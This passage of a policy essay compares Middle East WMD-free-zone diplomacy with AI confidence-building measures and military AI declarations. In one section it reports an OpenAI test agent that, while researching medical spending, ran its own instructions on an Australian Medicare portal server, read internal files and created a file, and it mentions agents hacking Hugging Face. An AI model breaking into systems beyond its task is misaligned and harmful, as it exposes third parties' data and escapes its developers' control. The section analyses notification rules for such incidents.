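Laajava then held five rounds of smaller, informal consultations between October 2013 and June 2014, three in the Swiss village of Glion and two in Geneva. Israel attended all five. Iran attended the first, so for two days that October Israeli, Iranian and Arab officials discussed the terms of a conference in the same room. ACRS had not achieved this because its organisers never invited Iran.

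The talks were designed to have low stakes. They were unofficial, they aimed only to set an agenda, and nothing could go forward unless everyone present agreed.

The participants still could not agree on the agenda, and a sixth round never took place. Israel wanted the conference to cover regional security in general, including conventional weapons and CBMs, while Arab governments wanted to limit it to weapons of mass destruction, as the 1995 resolution did. Neither position was unreasonable, since Israel's security concerns go well beyond nuclear weapons, and Arab diplomats remembered from ACRS how long a broad agenda could delay the one subject they had come to discuss.

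Israel attended the Glion talks, but they stalled over the same question that had ended ACRS, which was which steps should come first. This is some evidence that the absence of key states does not fully explain why regional forums fail. The evidence is modest because five short rounds are few for arms control talks, and the Latin American negotiators had needed more than two years.

### How the dispute broke the 2015 Review Conference

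When the NPT's members met again in New York in April and May 2015, the promised conference was three years late. Israel attended as an observer for the first time in twenty years. Egypt and the other Arab states no longer wanted to depend on Laajava or the three sponsors, and proposed that the UN secretary-general alone convene the conference within 180 days.

The president of the review conference proposed a compromise that drew on a Russian proposal. The secretary-general would have convened the zone conference by 1 March 2016, with decisions by consensus. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the compromise on the last day. The United States objected to what it called an arbitrary deadline, and to a process that could start without the agreement of all the region's states. Mikhail Ulyanov, the head of the Russian delegation, regretted the missed chance for dialogue. Israel's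 prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, thanked the United States.

Review conferences also work by consensus, so the dispute over this passage blocked the entire final document. By then, both sides accepted that the proposed regional conference should decide by consensus, which would have let Israel block any result, but they still disagreed over whether to set a date before Israel had agreed to attend. Egypt thought that without a date Israel could keep postponing the meeting indefinitely, as had happened since 2012. The United States thought that setting a date first would amount to ordering Israel to attend rather than inviting it.

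Egypt ended up with less than it might have had. A conference in March 2016 would probably have met without Israel, but all the NPT's members would have endorsed it, whereas the similar conference Egypt later got came from a divided General Assembly. The outcome was also bad for the United States, which let the review conference fail in order to protect Israel, a state with no vote there.

### The November Conference and its rules

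Three years later the Arab states took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. On 22 December 2018 the Assembly adopted decision 73/546 by 88 votes to 4, with 75 abstentions. Israel and the United States were among the four against. The Assembly asked the secretary-general to convene a one-week conference in New York every year until the region's states had finished a treaty. The decision kept the 1995 resolution as the terms of reference, along with the phrase about arrangements "freely arrived at".

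The conference has 24 members, made up of the 22 members of the Arab League plus Iran and Israel. The five nuclear-weapon states may attend as observers. The first session met in November 2019. The second, delayed a year by the pandemic, adopted rules of procedure and set up a working committee to continue the discussion between sessions. The United Nations' *Conference on Establishing Middle East Zone Free of Nuclear, Other Mass Destruction* describes the fifth session, which ended in November 2024 with the adoption of a report. Mauritania then handed the presidency, which changes each session, to Morocco.

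Substantive decisions require a consensus of the region's states, so Israel could attend and block any treaty it disliked. If it stays away, the members present can reach a consensus without it.

The United Nations' *Report of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East Zone* (2025) describes the committee's work under Morocco's presidency. The committee met in January 2025 to organise itself, then for three days in New York in March and three in Amman in May. Before the substantive meetings, the president circulated a discussion paper on each topic. Outside experts, including officials from the IAEA and the Latin American zone's agency, spoke first, and the delegates then discussed their remarks. The format is close to that of the 2011 forum, but it is repeated every year and has a treaty as its stated goal.

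There were three topics that year. Nobody disagreed about how the future zone should cooperate with the existing ones, but the other two topics were harder.

Negative security assurances are the promises that nuclear powers make in a zone's protocol. The members want these to be legally binding and without the reservations attached to earlier ones. Some also want to approach states outside both the region and the NPT, which would include India and Pakistan. But promises by outside powers would not address the Arab complaint about Israel's weapons, because Israel would join the zone itself rather than sign its protocol. The United States does not attend, which makes its promise hard to negotiate.

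The last topic was how to deal with suspected violations. Delegates broadly agreed that a government with a question about a neighbour should first ask it for an explanation, then hold consultations, and go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only when everything else had failed. Some wanted a regional body that could send fact-finding missions, but others thought the idea needed much more study. Some called the Additional Protocol critical for verification, while many stressed that it was voluntary.

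Israel's absence does not explain these last disagreements. The members could decide among themselves whether Kuwait may ask for a mission to Iran and whether every party has to accept the Additional Protocol. A forum can settle such questions without its key state, and the answers would matter to Israel if it ever joined.

### Why Israel and the United States stay away

Israel's first objection is to how the conference came about. It holds that a regional process can start only with the agreement of all the region's states, and that a UN vote cannot replace that agreement. The United States said in 2018 that it would not attend a conference that lacked the support of all the region's states, and would regard any outcome as illegitimate.

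The second objection is that the conference has a fixed purpose, a treaty that would end with Israel's disarmament, whereas Israel wants a broad dialogue on regional security. If Israel attended, it could use its veto only by refusing, year after year, what every other member wanted. From Israel's point of view, staying away attracts less blame than that. Former Israeli officials described to Sabet a fear of a slippery slope, which is consistent with this objection.

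The conference's own reports give Israel further reasons to stay away. In 2025 the members called Israel's absence a key challenge and said they wanted an inclusive process, but in the same document they condemned its wars in Gaza and Lebanon, its attacks on Iran, Qatar, Syria and Yemen, and remarks by Israeli officials in 2023 that they regarded as nuclear threats. They also called on Israel to join the NPT "without delay". Many governments outside the region would agree with much of this.

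Israel could block such paragraphs by attending, since they too need consensus. This is probably the best argument for it to go. But some members might not welcome Israel for the same reason, because they would have to negotiate with it instead of using the forum as a platform.

The Arab League's senior officials set up a group in January 2024 to approach Israel and the observer states. In 2025 the conference asked each president to meet the UN secretary-general, seek his help in bringing in the absent states, and report back.

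### The sessions of 2025 and 2026

The sixth session met from 17 to 21 November 2025. Twenty-two of the 24 members took part, and UNIDIR's *Sixth Session of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East* names the absent members as Israel and Comoros, which has no significant nuclear activity. Of the five observers, only the United States was absent. Attendance was nearly complete, but the conference still lacked Israel, the member whose weapons are its main subject.

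The members ended that session by agreeing to proceed in an "incremental" way and prepare "building blocks" for a treaty. Some said they would keep recording their points of agreement, partly so that future lawyers could see what a treaty's drafters had meant. They also stated that these discussions would not bind anyone later.

In the report, they also say that confidence-building and reducing nuclear risks are no alternative to disarmament and must not be a pretext for delaying it. The passage refers to Article VI of the NPT, so it is aimed mainly at the five nuclear-weapon states, but it fits the Arab view of Israel's "long corridor" equally well. Elsewhere the report records one opinion that a Middle East treaty may need extra CBMs because of the region's circumstances.

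Oman took over for 2026. Its committee spent the year on what a treaty would require and forbid, what the parties would declare, and how inspectors would verify it. The Omani Foreign Ministry's *Oman chairs meeting for Conference on a Middle East Weapons of Mass* (2026) reports that the last meeting, in early September, turned to the institutions the treaty would need and its relationship with existing agreements. These topics follow roughly the order in which a drafter would write a treaty, so the conference has moved some way from general debate towards a text.

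The five-day seventh session opened on 16 November 2026. According to the Lebanese broadcaster Al-Manar (2026), Oman's ambassador, Omar Al Kathiri, appealed to the states that had not yet taken part to join the negotiations and spoke of meeting all sides' legitimate concerns. Most of the opening debate was about a war among the members attending.

Kuwait's ambassador, Tareq Albanai, described Israel's undeclared capabilities and the unanswered questions about Iran's programme as problems that reinforce each other. Kuwait News (2026) reports that he also condemned Iranian attacks on Kuwait, the other Gulf states and Jordan. Bahrain did the same, and said Iran had resumed its missile and drone attacks that month, according to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam (2026). According to ABNA's *Iran's UN envoy criticizes Western double standards over nuclear non-proliferation*, Iran's envoy replied by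 condemning neighbours that had lent bases and territory for the American and Israeli attacks, and called Iran's strikes on American bases in the region self-defence.

A year earlier, the members had agreed fairly easily on a report that blamed Israel. Now the consensus rule allows Iran and the Gulf states to each keep the other's complaint out of a common text. Bahrain's delegate also looked ahead to Qatar's coming presidency. The mandate ends when a treaty is finished, so he evidently did not expect the members to finish one that week.

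The conference seems to have missed an opportunity. An incident hotline between Iran and the Gulf states, or a promise not to attack each other's power reactors like the one between India and Pakistan, would need neither Israel's signature nor a treaty on weapons of mass destruction. The members most at risk were already meeting every November. But the conference's mandate is to write a treaty, and a Gulf government whose airports are under fire may not think a conference on nuclear weapons is the best place to ask Iran for a hotline.

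### The zone in NPT and IAEA meetings in 2026

The conference has never replaced the older forums. Its members insist it is no substitute for the 1995 resolution, and in 2025 they said they expected the next NPT review conference to support that resolution's full implementation. Oman held an event on the zone during that review conference, which ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026.

Saudi Arabia, which might once have spoken only about Israel, also criticised Iran in its speech there. Its ambassador, Abdulaziz Al-Wasil, called Israel's refusal to join the NPT a main obstacle to the zone and reminded the sponsors of the 1995 resolution of their responsibility, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026). He also condemned Iranian attacks on his country and asked Iran, which is a party to the NPT, to cooperate fully with the IAEA.

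The 2026 review conference failed, mainly because of the dispute over how to describe Iran's non-compliance, according to Chatham House. In 2015 the dispute had concerned Israel, which was outside the treaty and needed an American objection to protect its position, but still had influence. Iran's membership did not make it easier to deal with, since it could itself object to any text about its conduct.

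The dispute over the zone also did not cause the failure of the 2022 review conference, which Russia blocked over the war in Ukraine. One explanation is that the November Conference gave Egypt another place to pursue its case, so it no longer needed to hold up the NPT's business. If so, the November Conference has had some value for NPT members far from the Middle East. But two review conferences are a small sample, and other disputes may have drawn attention away from the zone.

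In September 2026 the IAEA's General Conference again adopted Egypt's resolution on safeguards in the Middle East. Sada El-Balad (2026), an Egyptian outlet, reported 112 votes in favour and none against. That is eight fewer in favour than the year before, which might reflect a change of opinion or only a difference in attendance. Israel is a member of the IAEA, so it must have abstained or not voted rather than opposed the resolution.

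### Drafting a treaty without Israel

The members of the November Conference now have enough material to start drafting a treaty. They can complete the text and leave Israel to accept or reject it, or they can hold off on drafting so that Israel could still help shape it.

Waiting for Israel before drafting a text lets Israel set the timetable. It has stayed away from every session since 2019, and nothing its government has said suggests that it would attend if the text were left unwritten. A draft would turn a vague aspiration into terms that Israelis could examine. They might find the terms less alarming than they had supposed, or object to something specific that the drafters could fix. Cuba is an encouraging precedent. It refused to attend the talks on the Latin American treaty but ratified the treaty 35 years later.

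But Cuba had no nuclear weapons to give up when it ratified. A better comparison may be Argentina and Brazil, which eventually joined a treaty they had helped to write. Israel would have no such stake in a text written by its neighbours. It would also be the only state asked to dismantle an arsenal, and it is hard to see how anyone could plan the timetable and inspections for that without its government.

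Downs and his colleagues expected stricter terms when reluctant states stay away, but in the Middle East, Israel's absence may lead to weaker verification. Israel objects to disarming, but it would want much more intrusive inspection of Iran and the Arab states than many of them have been ready to accept. A draft by the present members would probably leave the Additional Protocol optional. Israel could then reject the treaty as too weak, and the Iranian case would make that a fair objection.

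The members could adopt a waiver like Tlatelolco's, which would let a finished treaty bind the willing states while Israel stayed out. It is less clear which states would use it. All the others have already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, so a treaty without Israel would mainly add a regional organisation and whatever promises the nuclear powers chose to make. The treaty would also ban chemical and biological weapons, and Egypt has never joined the worldwide ban on chemical weapons because it withholds such commitments until Israel makes commitments of its own. Egypt, the zone's main sponsor, would have to abandon that policy to join a treaty without Israel.

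Drafting a treaty without Israel makes more sense than bringing it into force without Israel. The members could write the articles that concern themselves, on declarations, consultations and fact-finding missions, and leave the chapter on dismantling weapons for a later negotiation with Israel. They would then have to keep the finished articles open to revision. Their habit of stating that nothing agreed so far is binding would help, though it looks timid in a treaty conference.

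Egypt might dislike a draft that leaves Israel's main obligation blank, because that would look like another deferral. But the committee has already spent a year on obligations, declarations and verification without Israel, and an unfinished treaty would give the next president something more definite to send the Israelis than another invitation.

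## Which AI confidence-building measures need which participants

India stayed outside an existing treaty, the NPT, but no such treaty exists for military AI or for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Governments therefore can't make joining one a condition of talks or hotlines. A strict participation-first policy would delay these measures until states had agreed on a treaty. States could still apply a weaker version and refuse each measure until every country concerned accepts it, though how sensible that is depends on the measure.

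### What full participation could mean

Nuclear safeguards depend on counting material, but an AI model is a set of computer files that someone can copy without anything going missing. Physical inspections and satellite pictures also reveal much less about whether a military system contains AI, how advanced it is or what it is for, according to Romansky (2025) in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*. Even an honest declaration could be wrong. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training.

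The NPT also assumes that a government controls the nuclear material on its territory. In AI, companies develop most frontier models, and Shoker and colleagues warn that officials may not know what capabilities exist inside their own borders. A government that signed an AI agreement without its companies' help might be promising something it could not check, and a company can make promises only about its own conduct.

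Full participation could mean that every state endorses a set of principles, which would be fairly easy but would bind nobody. It could mean that the leading developers and their governments all accept the same duties. Or it could mean that every state able to build or buy a dangerous system lets others check what it has. This last option would be the nearest equivalent of full-scope safeguards, but nobody has yet shown how to do it.

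Whether a state has endorsed a summit's document is a poor guide to whether it is willing to take part. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* describes five regional consultations that governments held in 2025 to prepare for the next REAIM summit on military AI. Many states that had not endorsed the previous summit's document kept attending them.

### The measures on offer

Shoker and colleagues report on a workshop that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, held with a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The participants proposed:

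- crisis hotlines
- sharing reports of incidents
- system cards, which are documents describing a model's intended uses, limits and test results
- marks that identify AI-generated content
- joint exercises, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- shared safety tests and data

None of these measures would limit what anyone may build. One reason may be that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the participants. Another, according to the proceedings, is that states rarely restrain their own capabilities without guarantees that their rivals will do the same.

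Romansky distinguishes behaviour-based measures, such as hotlines and regular talks, from capability-based ones, such as arms control, data exchange and verification. Governments have found behaviour-based measures easier. Three of the multilateral initiatives on military AI that Romansky reviewed explicitly emphasised exchanging practices, but there was no coherent agreement on capability-based measures.

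The workshop's list does not include notification of tests, a standard measure for missiles and army manoeuvres. The closest proposal is for states to share how they test and approve AI systems. Advance notice suits a test with a date and a place, such as a trial of uncrewed boats near a neighbour's waters. It is impractical for a company's ordinary testing, because OpenAI alone carries out billions of training and evaluation runs and no ministry could read a notice for each. A workable rule would have to be limited to the few tests in which a highly capable model can reach other people's computers.

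The measures differ in how many participants they need before they do any good:

| Measure | Smallest useful group | If others stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing how a military approves AI weapons | One state | Others still learn something |
| Hotline | Two states | It still works for those two |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | One nuclear-armed state | Its own arsenal is still safer |
| Notice of military tests | Two neighbours | It still prevents alarm between them |
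| Notice of an AI incident | The developer and the affected government | Incidents at other developers stay hidden |
| System cards and shared safety tests | The main developers, with their governments' consent | Knowledge of the missing models is poorer |
| Marks on AI-generated content | Nearly every developer | An unmarked picture may still be fake |
| Limit on a dangerous capability | Nearly every capable state | One state can defeat the purpose |

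### What one or two states can do

A hotline helps any two states that might misread each other, even if no other country joins. AI gives them a new reason to have one, because a government whose drone has crossed a border may need to explain that no human ordered the crossing.

A hotline works only if both sides answer it. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary. Shoker and colleagues cite researchers who thought that Chinese officers saw such lines as a licence for risky American behaviour, or feared blame for passing on bad news. A third power might also exploit a crisis line between two others. The workshop's participants expected that fake video and audio would eventually be able to hold a conversation, so an AI hotline would need a good way to verify who is calling.

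Two navies could also agree on what to do when their uncrewed vessels meet, much as the Americans and Soviets did for crewed ships in 1972. Shoker and colleagues cite Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's proposal for an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for the air and the sea. Such an agreement would help countries distinguish what a machine did from what its government intended.

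In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command software, so the statement is hard to verify. It also reveals little about either side's aims, but it may help prevent accidents.

Some measures need only one state. A government can publish its rules for approving AI weapons, as the United States does in a Pentagon directive. It can also mark its official videos so that other governments can tell them from forgeries.

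### What depends on the developers

Incident reports, system cards and shared safety tests all need the companies' participation, because they alone hold most of the information. Shoker and colleagues think companies will often agree to share it, since safety research is partly separate from performance research. For example, a company can publish a test for dangerous answers without revealing how it made its model more capable.

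Outsiders usually cannot check system cards, because a card often describes the original model while the public can use only a version with added safeguards. This matters more between rivals than between a company and its customers. A company or state could exaggerate what its model can do to impress an adversary, or understate it to avoid attention. The workshop's solution was to have several parties test models together.

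Joint testing itself requires trust. NATO's cyber defence centre attracted more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries to its annual exercise in 2022, but the participating countries are mostly on friendly terms. Shoker and colleagues concede that even simulations can be hard to organise where trust is low.

Companies could also share lists of requests a model should refuse, such as questions about making chemical weapons. They would need their governments' permission as well, because American export rules restrict some of this information even when it is shared for safety. Many companies avoid the problem by testing only with information the law does not control.

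The workshop did not settle what counts as an incident or why a company would report one. Some participants suggested giving states access to testing facilities and data if they accept monitoring. That might attract a small country, but the United States and China already have plenty of data. Two groups independently compared the body that might run such a scheme to an "IAEA for AI", a comparison the proceedings call potentially problematic. One difference is that the IAEA can offer help with reactors to states that lack them, while the leading AI states would gain little from an agency's help.

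### What nearly every capable state must accept

A limit on AI capabilities fails if any state able to exceed it does so, at least when a single system could do the damage. In an invented example, ten states could each build a model that helps its users make a dangerous virus, and one such model would be enough to cause the damage. If each state independently has a 95% chance of obeying a ban, the chance that all ten obey is about 60%. If nine join and comply but the tenth openly builds the model, the ban still fails.

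Other limits need fewer participants. If the danger is that two leading countries skip safety tests because they are racing each other, a limit between those two would remove much of the pressure to do so. The limit would last only while other countries stayed well behind, and AI know-how spreads faster than enrichment plants do.

Keeping AI weapons from armed groups also requires broad participation, because a single willing seller can supply them. Afina reports that people at the consultations worried about companies selling the same system to both sides of a conflict. Some suggested contracts that forbid sales to a buyer's adversaries, but such a contract binds only the company that signs it.

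Marks on AI-generated content are less demanding, but they too work poorly if many developers stay out. People would learn to trust unmarked pictures, including fakes made with tools from developers that add no marks. Universal participation would not fully solve this, since users can remove some marks by compressing an image or rewording text.

Verification affects who has to take part. In 2023 Shoker and colleagues found that efforts to detect misuse concentrated on hardware, because software spreads easily and escapes monitoring. If inspectors counted advanced chips, the states that make them or house them in data centres would have to join, including some with no leading AI company. Even that might not be enough, because better algorithms and freely available models let people do more with the chips they have.

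Romansky argues that CBMs don't need verification if they rely on exchanging information. This seems right for a hotline or an incident notice, where one false report doesn't make the true ones useless. The argument is much less convincing for a limit on capability, because each state's willingness to stop depends on knowing that the others have stopped.

An exercise at the 2025 consultations gives a hint of how governments might respond to outside checks. Participants played officials with two months to buy AI systems for a conflict, and each chose three of ten safeguards for each system. In the West Asian and Middle Eastern meeting, almost nobody chose an independent outside review, whereas Europeans and North Americans were generally open to one. Some in the Middle Eastern meeting linked this to fears of foreign interference and to the fact that their governments develop weapons in state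 agencies. Passing over a safeguard under time pressure doesn't necessarily mean rejecting it, but a government that hesitates to have its own purchases reviewed would probably be even more reluctant to admit a rival's inspector.

### The breach of an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks with little supervision, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the usual public safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run its own instructions on the server behind the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer.

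The agent read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. It was a minor breach by the standards of Australian hacking cases, but the government took three months to hear of it at the highest level:

| Delay | Dates in 2026 | Days | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until OpenAI recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Monitoring agents during tests |
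| Until it told the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | A deadline for notification |
| Until the prime minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 | A contact point that staff watch |

OpenAI recorded the incident by 12 August, so it may have known a little earlier. It found the breach while reviewing old test runs, after its agents hacked the American technology firm Hugging Face in July. It then sent its warning to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

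OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report, says that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to report such incidents, and said they would welcome a duty to report.

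Advance notice of tests would not have helped, because OpenAI did not expect its agent to enter an Australian server and would not have known whom to warn. A rule requiring developers to notify the affected government within 48 hours of discovering a breach would have helped. OpenAI met that standard for a later hack in New South Wales, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The rule would have cut the 29-day delay to two days, but the news would still have taken about 65 days, instead of 92, to reach the prime minister's office. Most of the remaining delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, so a deadline would be much more useful if developers also had to monitor their agents during tests. Kwon said OpenAI now does this in real time.

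Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said a notice should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Timeliness and completeness conflict, and OpenAI waited because it wanted its notice to be complete. A rule could require a short warning immediately and a full account later.

The measure needed only two participants, OpenAI and an Australian government with staff to read the messages. Neither the United States nor China had to agree. Australia now plans to impose such a duty by law. In November it proposed rapid notification of incidents, independent evaluation of models and a new regulator. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quotes ministers saying the rules would cover all frontier AI companies "that wish to operate in Australia". The proposal had no start date and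 no threshold for which companies it covers, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

A national law of this kind can reach foreign companies that want to sell in Australia. It would not reach a developer with no Australian business, even though that developer's agent could enter the same portal. In those cases Australia would need help from the developer's own government, so an international agreement would become useful.

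The law would also depend heavily on self-reporting, as nuclear safeguards do. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* says the regulator could penalise companies that don't report breaches quickly. But a company that thinks nobody will discover a breach may not report it, especially if the report could be used as evidence against it. The government's review recommended exploring protections for those who report, but Piper Alderman notes that the announcement left these out.

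Nobody seems to have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack, because Australia and the United States are allies. If the same agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server, officials there might well have suspected espionage, and a prompt notice would have been a confidence-building measure in the full sense. The notice would also have been harder to believe, because a government that had really been spying could blame a runaway agent too. Rivals might therefore need to see records of the test as well as a message.

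### Arguments for including everyone

Rules made by a small group may lack legitimacy. Romansky found that several African and Asian states had taken part in none of the eight initiatives on military AI, including those presented as global. Afina reports that many states would rather negotiate at the United Nations than outside it. They have reason to worry, since the states that write the first rules also tend to choose the definitions.

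This is a good reason to open an agreement to everyone, but a weaker reason to delay it until everyone has joined. Two governments can set up a hotline without making rules for Kenya. But if the leading developers agreed on what counts as a reportable incident, they would be deciding when Kenya gets a warning, and Kenya should have a say in that.

AI can also harm states that don't develop it. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Poorer countries that buy military AI may be unable to test it themselves, and some at the 2025 consultations feared they would have no legal remedy against a foreign supplier if the AI failed.

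A small group could give affected states some of the protections they need without those states having to join. For example, the main developers could promise to notify any government whose systems their agents enter. This would bind only a few parties but could benefit every country. The nuclear powers' promises to nuclear-weapon-free zones are narrower, since they cover only the zone's members. But notice is useful only to the extent that the recipient can act on it, and even Australia missed the email for a day and a half.

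Free-riding is the most serious argument for waiting. Romansky describes states that fear restricting themselves while their rivals remain unrestricted. That fear is often justified for limits on capability, and it would be sensible for a state to promise to accept such a limit once its main rivals do. The argument doesn't apply to incident notices, because a company that reports a breach loses some reputation and perhaps some customers, but its model remains as capable as before.

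### Arguments for starting with a few

Small groups can move faster. Shoker and colleagues note that bargaining takes less effort with fewer parties, and that states can revise or drop a voluntary measure more easily than a treaty. Speed matters when the technology changes within months. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention since 2014, and Romansky says much of the debate in this and other forums has been about definitions.

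But the number of delegations explains only part of the slow progress. Romansky also finds that secrecy and fear of spreading technology limit deep cooperation between rivals, and those obstacles would remain in talks between the rivals alone. The Glion talks between Israel and its neighbours failed even though they had far fewer participants than the UN has.

A small group can also agree on more demanding measures, though this is easiest among allies, who need confidence-building least. Romansky points to the technology partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, and to cooperation between China and Russia, as signs that states prefer to work with those who already agree with them. Such groups may develop good methods for sharing incident reports, but they do little to stop a crisis between the two camps unless the camps also talk to each other.

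The last argument, that the few states with the most capable AI can achieve most of what matters, is partly true of frontier models. A handful of companies could share safety tests and report most of the serious incidents. The argument is less true of military AI, because states can buy drones they could not have designed. Participants at the 2025 consultations said AI had helped to speed up recent escalation in South Asia. India and Pakistan could agree to notify each other of drone tests near their border whether or not the United States and China reach any agreement.

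A measure that starts with a few states can also add more later. Some participants suggested extending the pledge that Biden and Xi made on nuclear weapons to the other nuclear-armed states, and later to the wider international community. Each state that joined would make an accident a little less likely, and the states that had already made the pledge would not have had to wait for it.

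## Military AI agreements and who has joined them

Governments began issuing joint texts on military AI in 2023, and none of these made one state's participation depend on another's. Some were open to endorsement by any state. The UN General Assembly, where every member has a vote, took up the subject in 2024. The United States and China have become less supportive of the open texts, but they have made a few small agreements with each other. These efforts have involved many meetings but have not produced a binding rule.

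### The American declaration of 2023

The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, invited "all states" to join, according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*. Endorsing states agree that their military AI must comply with international humanitarian law and operate within a responsible human chain of command. Governments can apply the declaration's ten measures to their own forces, so a state gives up little by endorsing it before its rivals do.

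Thirty-two countries had endorsed the political declaration on military AI when Vice President Kamala Harris announced the endorsements on 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The total reached 47 later that month, Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. China and Russia were not among them.

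The endorsing states have done some practical work. UN Web TV's notice for a UN event, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, mentions exchanges between experts, sharing of good practice and help for states with less experience. The group appears to have done little in public since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. This is a weakness of building a group around one government's declaration, since no other member has an obvious duty to keep it going.

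### The three REAIM summits

Jenkins was speaking at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea hosted together. Two more have followed. The figures for the first two summits come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, and the figure for the third comes from Spain's official list:

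| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, says China stayed out of both earlier texts. The report seems to treat the two summits as one, because it describes a single "blueprint for action", which was the title of only the Seoul document.

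The 2023 signatories promised to develop and use military AI in line with their international legal obligations and without undermining international security. The Seoul text added that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The third text, REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, gives more detail on what governments should do at home. They should assess the risks of an AI system before deploying it, test it for defined uses and check that new weapons are lawful. They should also train the people who operate these systems, keep records that investigators can follow, and consider naming an official in each relevant department to coordinate the work.

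*Pathways to Action* also invites states to build confidence by sharing information about their policies and legal reviews, holding joint seminars and table-top exercises, exploring visits to each other's facilities, and considering arrangements for communicating in a crisis. These measures are voluntary, as was the notification of army manoeuvres under the Helsinki Final Act. But the Act specified which manoeuvres counted and how many days' notice to give, so a neighbour could tell whether a state had complied. The 2026 text asks states only to consider crisis communication arrangements, so a government can meet that request without setting one up.

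An expert commission set up by the Dutch government made five main recommendations, and RSIS finds that the summit adopted two of them, on international law and on human responsibility. It left out the other three, which called for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. The text never uses the word "nuclear", so it is weaker on nuclear weapons than the Seoul text.

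Downs and his colleagues expected a small group of willing states to agree on stricter terms than a large group would. That didn't happen in A Coruña, possibly because the drafters wanted wide support, as they presumably did with a Chinese delegation attending. Britain, France and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, endorsed the result. RSIS finds it unsurprising that such states would not accept conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

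### Who endorsed the 2026 text

When the summit closed on 5 February, newspapers reported that 35 of the 85 states attending had endorsed the text. RSIS counted 40 on 26 February. HCSS (2026), the Dutch research centre that runs the expert commission's secretariat, put the total at more than 40. By July, the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had 45 states. At least ten states therefore endorsed the text after the summit, but neither the United States nor China was among them.

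Support has fallen from more than 60 states at Seoul to 45, though early reports put the later figure at 35.

Thirty-one of the 45 states that have endorsed the text belong to the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation. Four are African: Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal. Morocco is the only one of the 24 members of the November Conference on a Middle East zone to have endorsed it. Eight NATO members have not, including the United States, Poland and the three Baltic states.

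Several states endorsed the text without their main rivals: Pakistan without India, South Korea without North Korea, and Ukraine without Russia. These governments evidently did not think the text would put them at a disadvantage, which is understandable because it lets each state decide how much to do.

### Why the United States and China stayed out

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives an English version of China's official account of the summit. In it, Li Chijiang, deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that weapon systems should always remain under human control and that states should give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage". He promised that China would not enter an AI arms race and would keep its policy transparent. He also wanted the United Nations to play its part, with rules based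 on broad consensus. The account does not explain why China declined to endorse the text.

Much of this is compatible with the text that China did not endorse. Li's preference for the UN suggests one reason for staying out, since China has more support there than at a summit where most of the willing states are European. But China endorsed the 2023 text, which also came from outside the UN, so this can't be the whole explanation.

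Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter who was not speaking for the government, offers other reasons. He writes that China found "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would preserve the lead of the states that had started first. China is still catching up and wants to keep its freedom to develop military AI. This is an old objection to arms control, and Argentina and Brazil raised similar ones against the NPT.

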